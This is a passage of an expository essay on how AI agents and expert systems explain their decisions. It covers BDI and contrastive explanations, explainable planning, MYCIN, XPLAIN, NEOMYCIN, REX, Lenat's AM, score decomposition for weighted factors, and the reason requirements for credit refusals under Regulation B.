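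The group that built the Full Spectrum Command explainer spent the next few years trying to add "why" questions. Lane, Core and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, call answering them a significant technological challenge. Their sample dialogue shows what an explainer can produce by reading out the log without giving reasons. The user moves to a new point in the replay, and an enemy soldier called Gligoric says he is withdrawing. When asked about his health at the same point, he says he has been killed in action. The two answers apparently come from separate entries in the data that the system does not compare.

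Core and colleagues explain why procedural code is so unhelpful. Suppose a fire team always throws a grenade into a room before entering. If a programmer has written this as a fixed sequence, the program contains no purpose for the grenade, and no explainer can find one there. The group therefore wanted each action's goal, preconditions and effects in a database that the explainer could search. There were three ways of getting them:

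| How the simulation stores behaviour | How the explainer gets the reasons | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| As plans with goals, preconditions and effects | Imports them automatically | Few simulations store them |
| As rules | A person marks which parts are preconditions and effects, then the program imports them | Someone may change a rule and forget its marks |
| As ordinary code | A person writes a separate description of the behaviour | Someone has to repeat every change in the description |

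People must mark the rules by hand because only some of their conditions are useful as reasons. For example, having ammunition is a real precondition for firing a weapon, but another condition may exist only to stop the same rule from triggering twice.

The group tried this on a simulated doctor. The trainee, playing a captain, has to persuade him to move a clinic. When the captain admits that an attack is coming, the doctor ends the conversation. In the review afterwards, the trainee asks why the negotiation failed, and the doctor says that he no longer trusted the captain. When the trainee asks why their "solidarity" fell, the doctor answers that the captain was committing to an act the doctor didn't want. These are proper reasons, but to produce them the group had to link single steps to English paraphrases. Hundreds of rules governed the doctor's negotiating and mental reasoning, and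 the group covered only those about trust. Like JEMAH's descriptions, the paraphrases could also fall out of date.

### Reading reasons from beliefs and goals

Much of that extra work is unnecessary if the agent already stores its goals, as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents do by design. A BDI agent's beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now and its plans for reaching them. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues argue for explaining such agents in the terms that people use to explain each other.

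Koeman and colleagues turn a BDI agent's trace into a chain of reasons. If their robot lifts some rubble, the explainer goes back through the trace to when the robot selected a plan containing that action. It then finds the event that called for a plan and the belief that made this plan usable, such as the robot's belief that it was in a certain square. The explanation stops there unless the user clicks for more. Further clicks lead back to something the robot perceived, or to a goal or belief the programmer gave it at the start.

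The agent can switch between several intentions, so the entry just before an action in the trace may be unrelated to it. The explainer therefore numbers each intention and looks for the most recent matching event with the same number. A dictionary supplies the English for each kind of fact, much as MYCIN's phrases did. The developers of a drone program for inspecting oil rigs thought the explanations would help their users, but Koeman and colleagues had not yet tested them formally.

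Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, starts from a tree of goals and plans instead. An agent wants coffee and can get it from the kitchen, from the office of a colleague called Ann, or from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen, and someone asks why it fetched the card. Winikoff's program gathers the goals above that action in the tree, the conditions that made it possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and a third kind of reason, called a valuing, which is a preference for one option over another. That makes six reasons. If the person asks "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two are left:

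| Kind of reason | Reason | Kept when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | It wanted kitchen coffee | No |
| Belief | It had its own card | Yes |
| Belief | A staff card was available | No |
| Belief | Ann was not in her office | No |
| Valuing | It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes |
| Valuing | It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No |

The program uses the foil to filter out reasons that can't explain the choice. Fetching its own card and fetching a colleague's are two branches of the same goal, so any reason above that goal in the tree applies equally to both and is left out. If the person names no foil, the program finds every action that could have replaced the chosen one and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them. Winikoff tested the filter on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once a full explanation had more than about 10 reasons,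 the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing with it.

This approach handles the retreating agent better than Debrief does. If the condition for retreating is "fuel low or ammunition low", the program reads that condition from the tree and reports all of it.

The valuings deserve more suspicion, because the program infers them instead of looking up a stored preference. If an option was available and the agent didn't take it, the program concludes that the agent preferred what it did take. That is safe when the agent chooses by preference. But some BDI agents take the first usable plan in the order the programmer wrote them, which is the default in the language that Koeman and colleagues use. Winikoff handles this with a separate kind of branch for ordered choices, which produces no valuings. If whoever draws the tree uses the wrong kind of branch for an ordered choice, the explanation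 will include a preference the agent didn't have.

### Which reasons people want

Even a short list of reasons may be too long, and designers disagree about which reasons to drop. Harbers and colleagues ran three small studies in which people chose, rated or wrote explanations for a simulated character's actions. Eight Dutch navy instructors explained the actions of characters fighting a fire aboard a ship. Of their 88 explanations, 62 gave one reason and 26 gave two. Harbers and colleagues could classify every reason as a belief or a goal.

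The studies differed on whether goals or beliefs make better explanations. Twenty people with no experience of firefighting chose a belief 97% of the time when the character did something only under certain conditions, and 85% of the time when it picked one of several options. The naval instructors tended to prefer goals. So did 30 people who judged a simulated cook making pancakes, although they rated goals and beliefs about the same for steps in a fixed sequence (2.9 and 2.8 out of 5).

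Harbers and colleagues suggest that newcomers need to be told the agent's beliefs because they can't infer them, while people who know the task can. This fits the finding in Miller's survey that people leave out a belief that is already clear to the listener. But the groups also faced different tasks and questions, so expertise may not fully explain the difference between them. Harbers and colleagues choose to give the belief and the goal directly above the action in the tree, except when the action is a choice between options. The nearest goal can then be useless, as in "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop", so they give the next goal up, which in this example is buying the ingredients.

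Two of their other remarks are more troubling for faithfulness. They show that a designer can arrange the same actions under different goals so that the agent behaves identically but explains itself differently. They also suggest adding background beliefs that the agent always holds, which make its explanations more informative without changing its behaviour. A replay like Debrief's would not reveal that a designer added such a belief only so that the agent could mention it. The plan now requires the belief, so removing it would block the action, and the replay would correctly identify it as a cause.

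*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) later reported that single reasons seem too short, and that people want a little more and particularly like explanations that include valuings. In Winikoff's 2026 study, 104 people compared full and contrastive explanations of a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive version in two of the six situations and the full version in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two.

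In one of the failures, the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation covered why it hadn't tossed the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may have been what people wanted to know. Winikoff recommends letting the user name the foil, the alternative that the action is compared with.

Winikoff's software picked the reasons in that study, but someone had to turn them into English by hand. A language model can now do this, and would probably make six reasons read more smoothly than a template could. It might also add a plausible seventh that the software didn't pick, such as that the shop's coffee was too expensive. Since the software has the list of reasons it picked, it can at least check each claim in the text against that list.

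### Trying the plan the person had in mind

Some agents use a planner instead of choosing from a tree of ready-made plans. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal using as little time or other resources as possible. A person who sees the result often has another plan in mind. To answer "why not plan B?", researchers in explainable planning add B to the problem as a requirement, run the planner again and compare the results.

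Suppose a hospital robot carries a crate across the yard, which takes 14 minutes, and a porter asks why it didn't use the lift. The planner searches for the best plan that includes the lift and finds one that takes 19 minutes, so the robot can answer that using the lift would have taken five minutes longer. The planner might instead find no workable plan that includes the lift, or it might find a better plan that its first search missed.

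Debrief changes the situation and checks whether the decision changes, while forcing plan B changes the decision in the same situation and compares what follows. Forcing plan B doesn't show how the planner reached its choice, because it works without a record of that process. The planner may never have considered the lift before the porter asked. If the planner guarantees the fastest plan, "the lift takes longer" is still a good reason, because a faster lift route would have changed the result. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, the same sentence justifies the choice but doesn't explain how the planner made it.

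The comparison also uses the planner's own criteria. If the planner counts only minutes, a porter can't learn from the explanation that the crate will get wet on the yard route.

### Correcting the listener's picture

The porter may not believe the robot's figure of 19 minutes, because as far as the porter knows, the lift route takes 11. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* proposes that the robot correct the porter's beliefs about the hospital, which researchers call model reconciliation. The planner needs two models of the task, its own and an estimate of the listener's. It searches for the smallest set of corrections to the listener's model that makes its plan the best option in that model.

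In the hospital, the two models differ in three ways, all of which affect only the lift route:

| Correction to the porter's model | Extra time | Lift route with this correction alone |
|---|---|---|
| The lift is running slowly | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Painters have closed a corridor upstairs | 2 minutes | 13 minutes |
| A door upstairs now needs a member of staff to open it | 2 minutes | 13 minutes |

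Only the slow lift is enough by itself, because it raises the porter's estimate to 15 minutes and the yard takes 14. The robot therefore says only that the lift is running slowly, which is true, short and relevant to the question.

It also misleads the porter about the lift route. When an engineer repairs the lift, the porter will expect the route to take 11 minutes again and the robot to start using it. In the robot's model, the route still takes 15 minutes because of the painters and the door, so the robot keeps crossing the yard. Giving all three corrections would have prevented that surprise, but it would have told the porter two things that the original question didn't require.

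Estimating the listener's model is the hardest part to get right. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a set of notes on programming such agents, calls knowing what the user does and doesn't know one of the biggest challenges for an explainer. If the robot wrongly assumes that the porter has heard about the lift, it may explain the painters instead and fail to convince the porter.

The robot's own model can also be wrong. If the painters finished yesterday and nobody updated the map, telling the porter that the corridor is closed makes the porter's understanding less accurate. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, by Dennis and Oren, describes an approach that suits this case better, although it is designed for BDI agents, not planners. Each side has its own account of the beliefs, plans and outside events that led to an action, and they reveal these accounts to each other step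 by step until they find where they differ. The porter could then tell the robot that the corridor is open.

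## What do reasons read off the rules leave out?

An agent can report truthfully which rule it followed and still leave the listener unable to see why anyone would want that rule. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, ran into this problem in the late 1970s when he wrote GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules came from specialists and MYCIN could already put them into English, so Clancey was surprised by how little the explanations helped a student, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. The explanations were faithful, but a student could not learn from them why a rule was right, or why MYCIN asked one question before another.

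### A rule without its reason

The rule that puzzled Clancey most was a short one: if the patient is under eight, don't prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay about it in April 1975, a few months after he joined the project. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The full argument runs like this:

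1. In a young child, tetracycline settles in the growing bones, through a process called chelation.
2. The child's permanent teeth turn black.
3. Nobody wants black teeth, so this counts as an undesirable change in the body.
4. The doctor should therefore not prescribe tetracycline.

MYCIN's rule goes straight from the child's age to step 4. A doctor who knows the steps in between also knows when to break the rule. If a child has a dangerous infection that tetracycline would treat, the doctor may decide to prescribe it anyway, because black teeth are better than death. The steps also help with the age limit, which Clancey's chapter gives as eight and his later essay as seven. Nothing in the rule shows which is right, but someone who knows about the teeth can at least work out that the limit should depend on when they finish forming.

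Not every rule needs this much support. Clancey sorted the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds, and three of them take only a sentence. Some rules are justified by a fact about the world, such as that a male patient is not pregnant, and others by a medical definition. Most of the rules about laboratory results are justified by the identifying properties of an organism, and Rule 009 appears to be one of these. A gram-negative coccus is probably Neisseria because that is what Neisseria looks like under the microscope. The fourth kind of justification is a causal argument, like the one behind the tetracycline rule, and it is harder to explain.

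According to Clancey, the certainty factors attached to causal rules usually combine how strongly the evidence points to a disease with how important it is to consider that disease when choosing a treatment. A doctor who reads "suggestive evidence" can't tell how much each judgement contributed to the certainty factor.

### Doctors who could not say why

Asking specialists for their reasons and storing the answers doesn't always supply what the rules leave out. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. When they did answer, they spoke so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reciting steps they had consciously gone through.

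According to Clancey, doctors skip the middle steps because those steps hardly ever change. Chelation works the same way in every child, so a doctor gains nothing by thinking about it each time. Some doctors may never have learned the causal story. In those cases the justification was already missing from the doctor's reasoning before the rule was written into MYCIN. Someone would have to look it up or work it out, and the result would be a claim about medicine rather than a record of how the doctor or the program decided.

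A justification can also be useful but false. Teachers have long told medical students to think of bacteria eating glucose, which helps the students remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited this account. A program that repeated it would correctly report the rule it had used but give a wrong reason for it, and the student would still learn to recognise the disease.

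By 1993 Clancey had come to think that people can give any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change, and he no longer saw a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct. The most useful rationalisations, he thought, record what was wrong with the rule's previous version. That would help the people who maintain the rules, but a student given the tetracycline rule would still need to be told about the drug's effect on teeth.

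### Questions in the order the rules arrived

In one consultation about meningitis, MYCIN's questions covered surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism and whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, then a throat infection, an ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. There was mostly no reasoning behind this order, although a student would naturally look for some.

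To work out which organisms might be causing a patient's meningitis, MYCIN tried the relevant rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". MYCIN therefore tried Rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, before Rule 543, which concerns steroids. If a doctor had asked why, the faithful answer would have been that Rule 535 had the lower number.

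The order probably did little harm to the diagnosis, because MYCIN tried all the relevant rules, but it mattered a good deal for teaching. A physician chooses the next question by considering which diseases are still possible, whereas a student who imitated MYCIN would learn to work through a list.

Some of MYCIN's ordering did have a purpose. The steroids rule checks that the patient has meningitis before it checks that the infection is bacterial, and its author put the conditions in that order deliberately. When Clancey listed MYCIN's goals in the order in which the program settled them, he found a sensible plan that went from the general to the particular:

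- Is there an infection?
- Is it meningitis?
- Is it bacterial?
- Which bacteria should the treatment cover?

This plan came from how MYCIN's authors had ordered the conditions in many separate rules. No rule stated it, so MYCIN followed the plan but could not describe it. MYCIN therefore could not answer "Why this first?" The order of the rules had no medical reason, and only the authors knew the medical reason for the order of the conditions.

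### Conditions that only look like medical reasons

Rule 535 has five conditions. If they all hold, there is weak evidence for two kinds of bacteria, *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) and *E. coli* (.2). MYCIN's English puts all five in the same form, but Clancey found that they do quite different jobs:

| Condition in Rule 535 | What it does |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | Sets the context, and makes MYCIN settle this question first |
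| Only circumstantial evidence is available | Sets the context |
| The meningitis is bacterial | Sets the context |
| The patient is over 17 | Stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | Gives the medical evidence |

Clancey calls the age condition a screening clause. It rests on the social assumption that children aren't alcoholics. A student who read the rule could easily conclude that adults are more likely to catch this infection, especially since age is real evidence in some other meningitis rules.

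A counterfactual test would not expose the mistake. If someone changes the patient's age from 40 to 16, Rule 535 fails, so age is one of the causes of MYCIN's conclusion. The test shows what the program depends on, but not whether the program checks age because it matters to the disease or only to avoid asking silly questions.

Clancey thought that MYCIN's rule writers should have put such assumptions in separate rules, for instance that a young patient is probably not an alcoholic. Rule 535 would then no longer need its age condition, and an explainer could identify the assumption as an assumption. He later recalled wondering how much this gained, since MYCIN contained nothing about what alcoholism is either way.

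Other relationships were missing. One rule linked a low white blood cell count (leukopenia) to three kinds of bacteria, but MYCIN had no entry for leukopenia, so it could not connect the condition to a weakened immune system. The rules never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Some terms also took on more meanings as authors added rules. "Significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. This did not make the program's conclusions worse, but a doctor who read that an organism was significant could not tell which meaning applied.

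Clancey still defended the simple format. Because every piece of knowledge had the same form, a small group could build and test MYCIN quickly, when little was known about building such programs. The uniform format made the rules easy to write, but it also hid what each part was for.

### Where to stop

Once a program can give the reason behind a rule, a listener can ask for the reason behind that reason, and the causal chain doesn't determine where the explanation should stop. For example, tetracycline blackens teeth because of chelation, but a listener could then ask how chelation happens and which molecules take part. Clancey notes that these questions soon lead to the theory of chemical bonds.

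*Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype that fits its explanations to the user's knowledge. The system's builder gives each concept a number for its complexity, and the user states an expertise level from 1 to 10. The program mentions concepts whose complexity lies between the user's expertise level and two points above it. It always keeps both ends of the reasoning chain and fills any gap with a broader statement. A separate importance rating can keep a key concept in the explanation whatever its complexity.

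Their example is how overactive parathyroid glands lead to kidney stones. A user at level 3 learns that the glands raise the calcium in the blood and that the calcium causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program raises the upper limit by another two points. The user then learns that the glands cause bone to break down, that this raises the calcium in the blood and in turn the urine, and that the calcium in the urine causes the stones. A user at level 7 who asks about the bone breakdown gets the biochemistry behind it.

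Each version is true, and the user can ask for the steps it leaves out. But someone has to rate every concept, and using a single number for expertise means assuming that people who know one part of medicine well know the rest equally well. The chain also ends where the builder stopped encoding it, and there the program can only offer a short passage that the builder wrote in advance.

Clancey suggests moving towards general ideas instead of finer detail. An explanation satisfies people, he argues, once it reaches a pattern they already know. Most people stop asking about tetracycline when they hear about the teeth, because they recognise an unwanted side effect and don't need to know why anyone would dislike it. The white blood cell rule works in the same way:

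- A low count means that the patient's immune system is weak.
- Patients with weak immune systems catch infections from bacteria that normally live in the body.
- *E. coli* and the other two bacteria in the rule's conclusion are of that kind.

Clancey tested the idea with a program that explained MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. The program removed the context and screening conditions, which left a single piece of evidence in the vast majority of rules. It then related that evidence to a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For Rule 535, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader had to know already that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels in the blood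 from the lungs to the brain's lining.

This is a more natural stopping point than a number, and it is consistent with Miller's view that an explanation should fit what the listener already believes. It is also a test of plausibility, and the story about bacteria eating glucose reaches a familiar pattern very quickly.

### Deriving the program from its reasons

*Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) sorts explanations by the knowledge they need, using the example of a program that diagnoses a car with a clogged fuel filter. A trace of the program's rules can show that the engine spluttered and that a spluttering engine may have a faulty filter. The program also needs a record of its strategy to explain why it checked the fuel system first, and a causal model in which petrol has to reach the carburettor to explain why a clogged filter stops an engine. MYCIN's rules supply only the first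 kind of explanation, so researchers who wanted the others had to add knowledge to the system.

William Swartout built the causal model into XPLAIN before there were any rules. He wanted a program to advise doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug, and he wrote another program, called the Writer, to produce it. The Writer used a domain model, which held facts and causes, and a set of domain principles, which held general methods for getting things done. Each principle had a goal, a method, and a rationale that defined when the principle applied.

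One of Swartout's principles had the goal of anticipating harm from a drug. Its rationale was that some finding about the patient can cause the same dangerous change as the drug, and its method was to reduce the dose when that finding is present. The domain model contained the fact that raised calcium in the blood can disturb the heart's rhythm, as digitalis can. The Writer matched this fact to the principle and produced code that checks the patient's calcium and lowers the dose if calcium is high. It recorded this step and every other step from the overall goal down to the finished instructions. When a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, an explainer could follow the record back to calcium's effect on heart rhythm.

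Unlike a note beside a rule, XPLAIN's justifications are therefore connected to the program's behaviour. JEMAH's descriptions could fall out of date because the program ran without them. In XPLAIN, if someone deletes the fact about calcium from the domain model and runs the Writer again, the calcium check disappears from the advice program. The reason the doctor reads helped cause the instruction, although it did so when the Writer produced the program, not during the consultation.

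XPLAIN could also mark steps by the kind of user who would care about them, so doctors would not have to read about the program's internal bookkeeping. Southwick notes that because the Writer produced the advice program automatically, someone could change the program by changing the knowledge and running the Writer again.

Swartout and his colleagues extended the approach in a framework called the Explainable Expert System. It kept more kinds of knowledge separate, including definitions of terms and the trade-offs between methods, so that a program could also explain why it used one method when another would have worked.

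This method takes a great deal of work before the program gives any advice, because someone has to supply the causal model and the principles in a form the Writer can use. It can't be added to a program like MYCIN that people have already written by hand. It also depends on someone knowing the justification for each rule. Where Clancey's physicians followed a rule that worked but could not say why, the Writer would have nothing to derive it from. The principles need justifying too. XPLAIN could report that it followed the principle of reducing the dose, but the reason for that principle would have to come from somewhere else.

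### Writing the strategy down

A rule can also control the use of other rules. Randall Davis had already tried this in MYCIN with "meta-rules". One meta-rule, for pelvic abscesses, puts rules about one family of bacteria ahead of rules about another. Clancey objected that it was still only an instruction. It omitted the principle behind the ordering, which was to consider common causes first, and the fact that the first family was the more common cause of pelvic infections.

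NEOMYCIN, which Clancey and his colleagues built by reorganising MYCIN's knowledge, states such principles in general terms and stores the medicine separately. One of its meta-rules is to pursue unusual causes if there are any, and it comes after the one for common causes. Suppose the program is considering bacterial meningitis:

1. It looks up the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis and finds several groups of bacteria, including the gram-negative rods.
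2. It adds these to its list of possibilities and takes them up in turn.
3. For the gram-negative rods, a low white blood cell count would be relevant evidence.
4. Before asking about the count, it asks the broader question of whether anything has weakened the patient's defences.

The program can now report a reason for the order of its questions. In Southwick's example, a doctor asks why it matters whether a patient called Mary has been in hospital recently. NEOMYCIN answers that it is filling out the diagnostic picture by looking into her medical history, whereas MYCIN would have quoted a rule. NEOMYCIN's answer is as faithful as a quoted rule, because the program chose the question by following the strategy it describes.

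It took many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to work out what the conditions in those rules were for. Clancey warns that the new format may burden experts, since it requires them to classify their own knowledge.

Making the strategy explicit did not get rid of arbitrary order either. NEOMYCIN had several meta-rules for choosing the next question, based for example on what makes a disease possible or on its most likely symptom. Clancey and his colleagues had no theory about which should come first, so they ordered them arbitrarily. If a doctor had asked why one came before another, the answer would have been the same as for Rules 535 and 543.

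Clancey pointed out in 1993 that writing down the conditions for a strategy can also make the strategy less useful. NEOMYCIN had a meta-rule for asking general questions before specific ones. A doctor might do this when in a hurry, or when the specific finding is rare. If the meta-rule spelled out those conditions, the program could justify its question much better, but it would need information on how common every finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It would also stop asking the general question in cases that nobody had thought to list.

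### Building a separate story

Michael Wick and William Thompson, who built a program called REX in the early 1990s, gave up the idea that an explanation should follow the reasoning. They argued that the best way to solve a problem is often a poor way to explain the solution, and that human experts tend to reconstruct an argument afterwards instead of retracing their steps. REX does the same for an expert system. It takes the system's conclusion and some of the information the system used, then searches its own store of knowledge for a convincing path from the evidence to the conclusion.

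In one example, an expert system looks for the cause of a problem with a concrete dam. REX's explanation is that water washed away soil from under the dam and the drainage pipes broke. The water then drained too slowly, its pressure built up, and the dam slid. An engineer can follow this much more easily than a list of rules in the order the program tried them.

The designer can decide how much of the original reasoning REX has to follow, and the faithfulness of the story depends on that choice. Suppose the expert system reached its conclusion from the broken pipes and the slow drainage alone. The water pressure would then appear in the story although it played no part in the decision, and removing it in a counterfactual test would not change the conclusion. If REX received only the conclusion, its story would be a rationalisation. The more of the reasoning REX has to follow, the closer its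 story gets to an explanation, but the story also includes more of the clutter that Wick and Thompson wanted to avoid.

Such a story can still serve as a justification. Clancey observed that doctors reach a diagnosis through loose associations and only afterwards make a causal argument to prove it, for example that bacteria in a patient's blood must have come from the lungs because the patient has pneumonia. The argument checks that everything fits. If REX couldn't find a sensible story for a conclusion, that would be a good reason to recheck the conclusion. But a good story is poor evidence that the expert system's rules are sound, because REX's argument may be better than the reasoning in the rules. Someone who has to correct those rules therefore needs the trace.

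### When a program acts on its reasons

The systems described so far give reasons mainly for people to read. Douglas Lenat's AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics, also used reasons to decide what to do next. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) describes how AM started with about 100 simple concepts, such as sets, and roughly 250 heuristic rules for developing them. In an hour of computing, it arrived at numbers, arithmetic and primes, and conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes.

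AM kept a list of possible tasks. A task could not get on the list without at least one reason for doing it, and the number and strength of its reasons determined its place. AM always took the task at the top. For example, it once tested whether randomly chosen pairs of lists were equal and found that only 2 pairs out of 242 were. A heuristic rule covers tests that almost always fail, and it made AM propose a new task, which was to look for a more general version of equality. The reason it attached was that a slightly less restrictive concept might be much more interesting. The rule also gave the reason a rating, which was the number of failures divided by the number of successes:

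240 ÷ 2 = 120

The new task went onto the list between one rated 128 and one rated 104. When AM got to that task, it produced several new concepts, including that of having the same length.

Without this reason AM would not have had the task, but the program used only its rating of 120. Lenat writes that a single positive number was enough to characterise the value of a reason, and he lists this among the "convenient falsehoods" that made the program possible. The English came from templates and was there for the person watching. If someone had replaced the sentence with nonsense and kept the rating, AM would presumably have done the same things in the same order.

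Another problem is that the number measures how rarely the test succeeded, while the sentence is about how interesting a looser test might be. The same formula would give a reason a rating of 1,000 if its test had succeeded once and failed 1,000 times, but nothing suggests that loosening that test would be eight times as rewarding. Lenat's rule relies on an assumed link between rarity and interest, which AM had no way to check.

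AM also couldn't tell when a reason had stopped making sense. Under one of its rules, which came from work on sets, the union of two sets was interesting if it had properties that neither set had. AM later built addition out of union and began to study primes that add up to another prime. It then used the old rule to search for sums with properties that neither prime had. The search was fruitless, and Lenat admits that it showed a fundamental lack of understanding of numbers. He thought AM's main deficiency was that it couldn't reason about its own heuristic rules. He had placed so few restrictions on how the rules were written that AM could hardly analyse them.

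AM printed its reasons as it ran, but in the sample Lenat published they appear without their ratings. When AM set out to find the divisors of various numbers, it gave three reasons: it had no examples yet, multiplication had turned out to be very interesting, and it had only just defined the concept. A reader can't tell whether AM chose the task almost entirely for one of these reasons.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna doubted whether even AM's published rules clearly explained how it worked. In *AM* (1984), they call the program's techniques "somewhat obscure" in spite of its performance. They use it to illustrate a wider complaint that much artificial intelligence research consists of large, impressive programs with unclear theoretical content.

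Lenat agreed with the general complaint but wished that they had chosen another program. He maintained that he had described AM's method of control correctly, but accepted that his descriptions of some rules were inadequate. He had sometimes printed one large block of code as three separate English rules. Counted by blocks, the program had about 150 rules, some of them very big. He had also left out each rule's opening condition to avoid repeating the section headings. Much of AM's power, he wrote, came from writing small LISP programs and testing them. Someone who took the English list as a record of what AM ran would therefore have been partly wrong. That mistake was less likely with MYCIN's translated rules. Lenat wrote that experience with AM and MYCIN had since shown why programmers should keep rules separate in the code as well as on paper.

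## Which reasons should be given when many weighted factors decide?

AM ranked its tasks by a number, and many other heuristic agents choose actions by adding up scores. A delivery robot might give a route points for saving time, take points off for crowds and battery use, and follow the route with the highest total. Every factor goes into every total, so no single rule is the reason for the choice. A full rule trace would list the same factors for each route, so the explainer would still have to decide which to mention.

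### Why route A?

Suppose the robot uses this formula:

score = 3 × time saved − 2 × crowding − 1 × battery use

It has three routes to choose from:

| Route | Time saved | Crowding | Battery use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 − 6 − 2 = 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 − 8 − 1 = 3 |

The robot takes route A. The largest number in A's score is the 12 for time saved, but saving time can't be why the robot preferred A to C, because C saves exactly as much time.

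It works better to pick a foil and split up the lead over it. If *f* stands for the value of a factor and *w* for its weight (negative for things the robot avoids), the lead of action *a* over action *b* is:

lead = sum over all factors of *w* × (*f* for *a* − *f* for *b*)

For route A, this gives a different answer for each foil:

| Factor | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 3 × (4 − 2) = +6 | 3 × (4 − 4) = 0 |
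| Crowding | −2 × (3 − 1) = −4 | −2 × (3 − 4) = +2 |
| Battery use | −1 × (2 − 1) = −1 | −1 × (2 − 1) = −1 |
| Lead | +1 | +1 |

The robot chose route A over B because A is faster, even though it is more crowded, and over C because A is less crowded. If the person doesn't say which route to compare A with, the robot could compare it with the average of the other two. It would then give speed as the reason for choosing A (+3) and crowding as a point against it (−1), which would mislead anyone who was wondering about C.

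Differences are also safer than raw terms because they don't depend on which zero point the programmer chooses. Suppose the programmer measured time saved against a faster reference route, which lowered every value by 4. A's time term would then be zero, and speed would seem irrelevant. But all three scores would fall by 12, so the robot would still take A, and speed would still give A 6 points over B.

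"Because it was faster" is a faithful answer to someone who asks about B, but it leaves out how close the decision was. Speed gave A a 6-point advantage, which the other factors reduced to 1. If crowding on route A rose from 3 to 4, A's score would drop to 2 and the robot would take another route. Lowering the weight on time from 3 to 2.4 would also make it choose B, which would then score 1.8 to A's 1.6. A person who heard only about speed would probably expect the robot to take A even on a busier day. "It was faster, which only just made up for the crowds" is a much better answer.

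The explanation also depends on how the programmer divided the factors. If time saved were split into two factors, one for corridors and one for lifts, each might contribute 3 points to the lead over B. Crowding, at −4, would then be the largest item in the comparison, although the robot would behave the same way. The formula also doesn't justify the weights, and only the programmer could explain them. Researchers use the same kind of subtraction on some trained agents and call it reward decomposition.

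### Turning points into reasons for refusing a loan

Lenders have faced this problem for decades. A traditional credit scoring system gives an applicant points for facts such as a good payment record, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is below a qualifying score. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons to the people they refuse. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B under the act, requires those reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score.

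The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to those of either method.

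The two averages can name different reasons. Suppose a woman applies to a lender whose pass mark is 60:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 25 | 36 | 40 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| Time at address | 5 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 61 | 72 | 100 |

Compared with people who just passed, she lost the most points on her time at her address, where she is 11 behind, against 5 on each of the other factors. Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on her payment history, where she is 16 behind, against 9 for debts and 7 for her address. The two comparisons could differ in this way if many of the people who just pass have poor payment records but make up for them by having lived in one place for years.

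The lender could truthfully give either factor as the main reason. Both sets of shortfalls come from points the system used, and the calculation that led to the refusal contains no baseline. Listing all three factors would avoid the problem here, but most scoring systems have more than three, and according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

She can't learn from either method what would have got her the loan. She was 20 points short. Time at address comes first under the first method, but on its own, even the maximum score for it would have raised her total only to 55. A perfect payment history would have brought her to exactly the 60 she needed, and a perfect score for debts would have brought her to 65, but debts don't come first under either method.

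The commentary puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. A lender must give the actual reason, for example "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to justify the factor or explain how it counted. A notice may read "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The applicant may therefore learn which factor mattered but not why, much as with Clancey's tetracycline rule.

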